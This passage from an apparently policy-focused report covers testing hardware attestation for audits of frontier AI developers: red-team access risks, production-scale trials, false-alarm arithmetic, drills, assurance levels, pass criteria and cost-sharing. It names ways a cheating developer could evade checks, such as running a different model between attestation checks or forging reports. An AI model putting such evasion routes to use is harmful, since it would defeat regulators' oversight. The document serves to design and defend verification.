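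The highest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. This works best when there are many chips to sample from. If one of 30 caged servers is compromised, destroying three to inspect them gives a 10% chance of finding it. In a fleet of many thousands where 1% are compromised, inspecting about 300 this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

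Giving a red team access to the system is itself a security risk. Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of outside access to a model, and they rate the ability to change its internals as the highest overall risk. Access to the servers that run the model is also dangerous, because a developer may struggle to detect and remove leftover access. They recommend logins that expire automatically, recorded sessions and a final check that no access remains open. Their ratings come from expert workshops supported by Google and don't cover access by regulators, but the same controls would suit a regulator's red team just as well. Testing with an open model of similar size instead of the secret weights would remove most of the danger of theft, and a forged report would be just as revealing.

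### Stage 5: a trial at production scale

A developer could pass every test so far on a handful of servers, so the next step is a trial on a frontier model's public service. Ninety days would probably be long enough to include a model update, a firmware patch and some hardware repairs. The trial should cover both Intel and AMD processors and more than one generation of GPU, because many faults appear only in particular combinations. For the first month, the system would record its results without acting on them. After that, users' apps would not connect to any server that failed.

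During the trial, the evaluator would secretly run a different model on a few servers to test whether the system detects it. The evaluator should also record how much work the checks create. Charnock and colleagues expect that secure enclaves will have to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can use them reliably at scale. They note, for example, that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

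False alarms could account for much of that work. Suppose 10,000 machines each send a report every hour, and 0.1% of the reports fail by accident:

10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240 false alarms a day

If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, that is 60 hours of work a day. This would occupy eight people full time, more than a fifth of the AI Office's evaluation unit. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and measuring the true rate is one of the main reasons for the trial.

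An automatic second check would remove most of these alarms. If accidental failures are independent, only one in a thousand would fail again, which leaves about one alarm every four days. But some causes, such as an expired certificate, persist, and if they account for a tenth of the failures, staff will still have about 24 cases a day. The system also has to record the first failure and use a new nonce for the second check. Otherwise a cheat could run the wrong model between checks and restore the right one whenever a check failed.

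Some faults affect every machine at once. If the developer releases an update and forgets to publish its reference value, reports from all 10,000 healthy machines will fail within the hour. Adding a bad release to the approved list is more dangerous, because every report will then pass. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that one bad software release can make a whole fleet unsafe, even if the hardware is trustworthy. Staff should therefore investigate a sudden change across the fleet as one event and give a new entry on the approved list more attention than a single failed report.

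### Stage 6: drills and retesting

The regulator and the developer also need to practise for the day when part of the system stops being trustworthy.

In the first drill, the regulator announces an imaginary flaw in the firmware that most of the servers run. Staff have to work out which stored test results came from affected machines, install a patch and repeat the doubtful tests. If the developer can update 500 servers a day, updating 10,000 will take 20 days. Rejecting the old firmware at once would shut down the service, but accepting it for 20 days would leave servers running with a known flaw. The regulator should decide beforehand how long to accept old firmware, and allow less time when a flaw lets someone forge reports.

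A second drill treats one of the chip maker's intermediate keys as stolen. It measures how long the users' apps take to learn of the revocation and how long legitimate servers take to get new certificates. It also tests whether the regulator can still show which reports arrived before the theft.

The third drill should test what happens when the verifier stops and when it gives an incomplete answer. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a medium-severity flaw that could cause the library that checks TDX reports to omit details a customer needs to judge whether a machine is secure. Every program that depends on the verifier therefore has to treat a missing field as a failure. A second verifier helps only if it doesn't use the same library.

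*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking things more often the faster they change. A company's governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. Under this approach, the developer would repeat the fault trials automatically with every software release, and a red team would return at least once a year and for each new generation of chips. The drills could take place twice a year.

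### Levels of assurance

How much testing a regulator needs depends on how it will use the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
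| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | New methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in trusted cryptography |

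Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4. The paper, published in January 2026, estimated that AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if major investment began soon. That estimate now looks optimistic, given TEE.fail and DDRop. Even AAL-4 can miss cryptographic weaknesses like those announced in December.

### Pass criteria for three uses

The levels describe how deeply auditors investigate, but not how well the technical system must perform before they rely on it. The criteria below are a proposal that no authority has adopted. Their numbers follow from the arithmetic and the known attacks.

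| | Supporting evidence in an audit | Condition of market access | Enforcement against a hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Mistakes and individual dishonest employees | The developer, with the test at a neutral host | The developer, with help from a government |
| Fault trials, none missed | 59 of each kind | 299 of each kind | 2,995 of each kind |
| Red team | Software attacks; no serious flaw left open | Physical access to identical servers, and an attempt to defeat the host's custody; no forged result accepted | Several teams with no shared funder or supplier; no forged result accepted |
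| Production trial | Not needed for a single test | 90 days, covering every route into the product | One year, with chip makers under different governments |
| Other evidence | Documents and staff interviews | A full rerun of the test on a separate machine | Inspections, chip counts and protected informants |
| Could a system pass now? | Probably, for one test on one server | No | No |

Testers need to run more fault trials because a determined cheat can keep trying. If a system misses 5% of faults, at least one of 100 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. At a miss rate of 1% the chance is 63%, and at 0.1% it is just under 10%. An honest company that makes an occasional mistake won't try 100 times, so a weaker bound on the miss rate is enough when attestation only supports other evidence.

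A false alarm can also do serious harm by keeping a lawful product off the market. A failed check should lead to a second check and then a rerun by people, and the developer should have a chance to respond before the regulator imposes a ban. Developers might also refuse to take part in the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company denies access without adequate reason, with a fair process for settling disputes.

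Attestation can't support enforcement against a hostile party by itself. Ansari rates enclaves as still needing research before governments could use them this way, and physical inspection as deployable now, although inspections are labour-intensive and can't be continuous. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, similarly finds that no single method is enough, and that several largely independent ones would back each other up. Under either approach, regulators would have reason to send inspectors after a failed attestation, and could still have reason to after a successful one.

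Nuclear safeguards work in much this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines seals, cameras, material accounts and inspections, and sets its detection goals as an amount and a deadline. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect the diversion of 8 kg within about a month. An AI treaty could set a similar goal, such as detecting a hidden job of 10^24 operations within 60 days. Attestation of declared machines would not reveal undeclared ones, and the agency had the same problem in Iraq. Until the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors verified the material Iraq had declared while the country ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

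### Who could afford it

Testing on this scale could exclude the developers and regulators with the least money. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 million in revenue, but 0.2% for one at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois audit law. Testing the verification hardware would add to that cost.

However, most of the programme tests the platform rather than the developer. The certificates, the physical attacks and most of the fault trials apply to a particular combination of chips, firmware and verifier, so every developer that rents it could rely on the results. If these tests cost $5 million and 20 developers split the cost equally, each would pay $250,000. A small developer, which probably rents its servers, would then need only its own written claim, a hash of its model and a short set of trials.

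Sharing has drawbacks. A flaw the testers missed would affect all 20 developers at once. Sharing would also strengthen the large cloud companies, some of which sell models that compete with their own customers. A regulator could limit this by paying to have a public computing centre tested as well.

Regulators can share results too. About thirty countries already recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates at the lower levels of assurance. For the highest levels, governments tend to trust only their own laboratories or those of close allies, so sharing would be less help to a small country trying to enforce rules against a hostile party.

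The requirements can also vary with the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 in the near term only for the companies closest to the state of the art. A developer with modest means could skip attestation and let a neutral host rerun its test. That option would need far fewer specialised tests.

The objection is strongest for market access, where a single rule could apply to companies of very different sizes. A levy proportional to revenue would put most of the cost on the largest developers. The levy would also help keep auditors independent, because the paper proposes that auditors at AAL-3 and above take no payment from the company they audit. A regulator that can't raise the money can still use attestation as supporting evidence, which requires much cheaper tests, and rely on reruns and inspections for decisions that could keep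 a product off the market.
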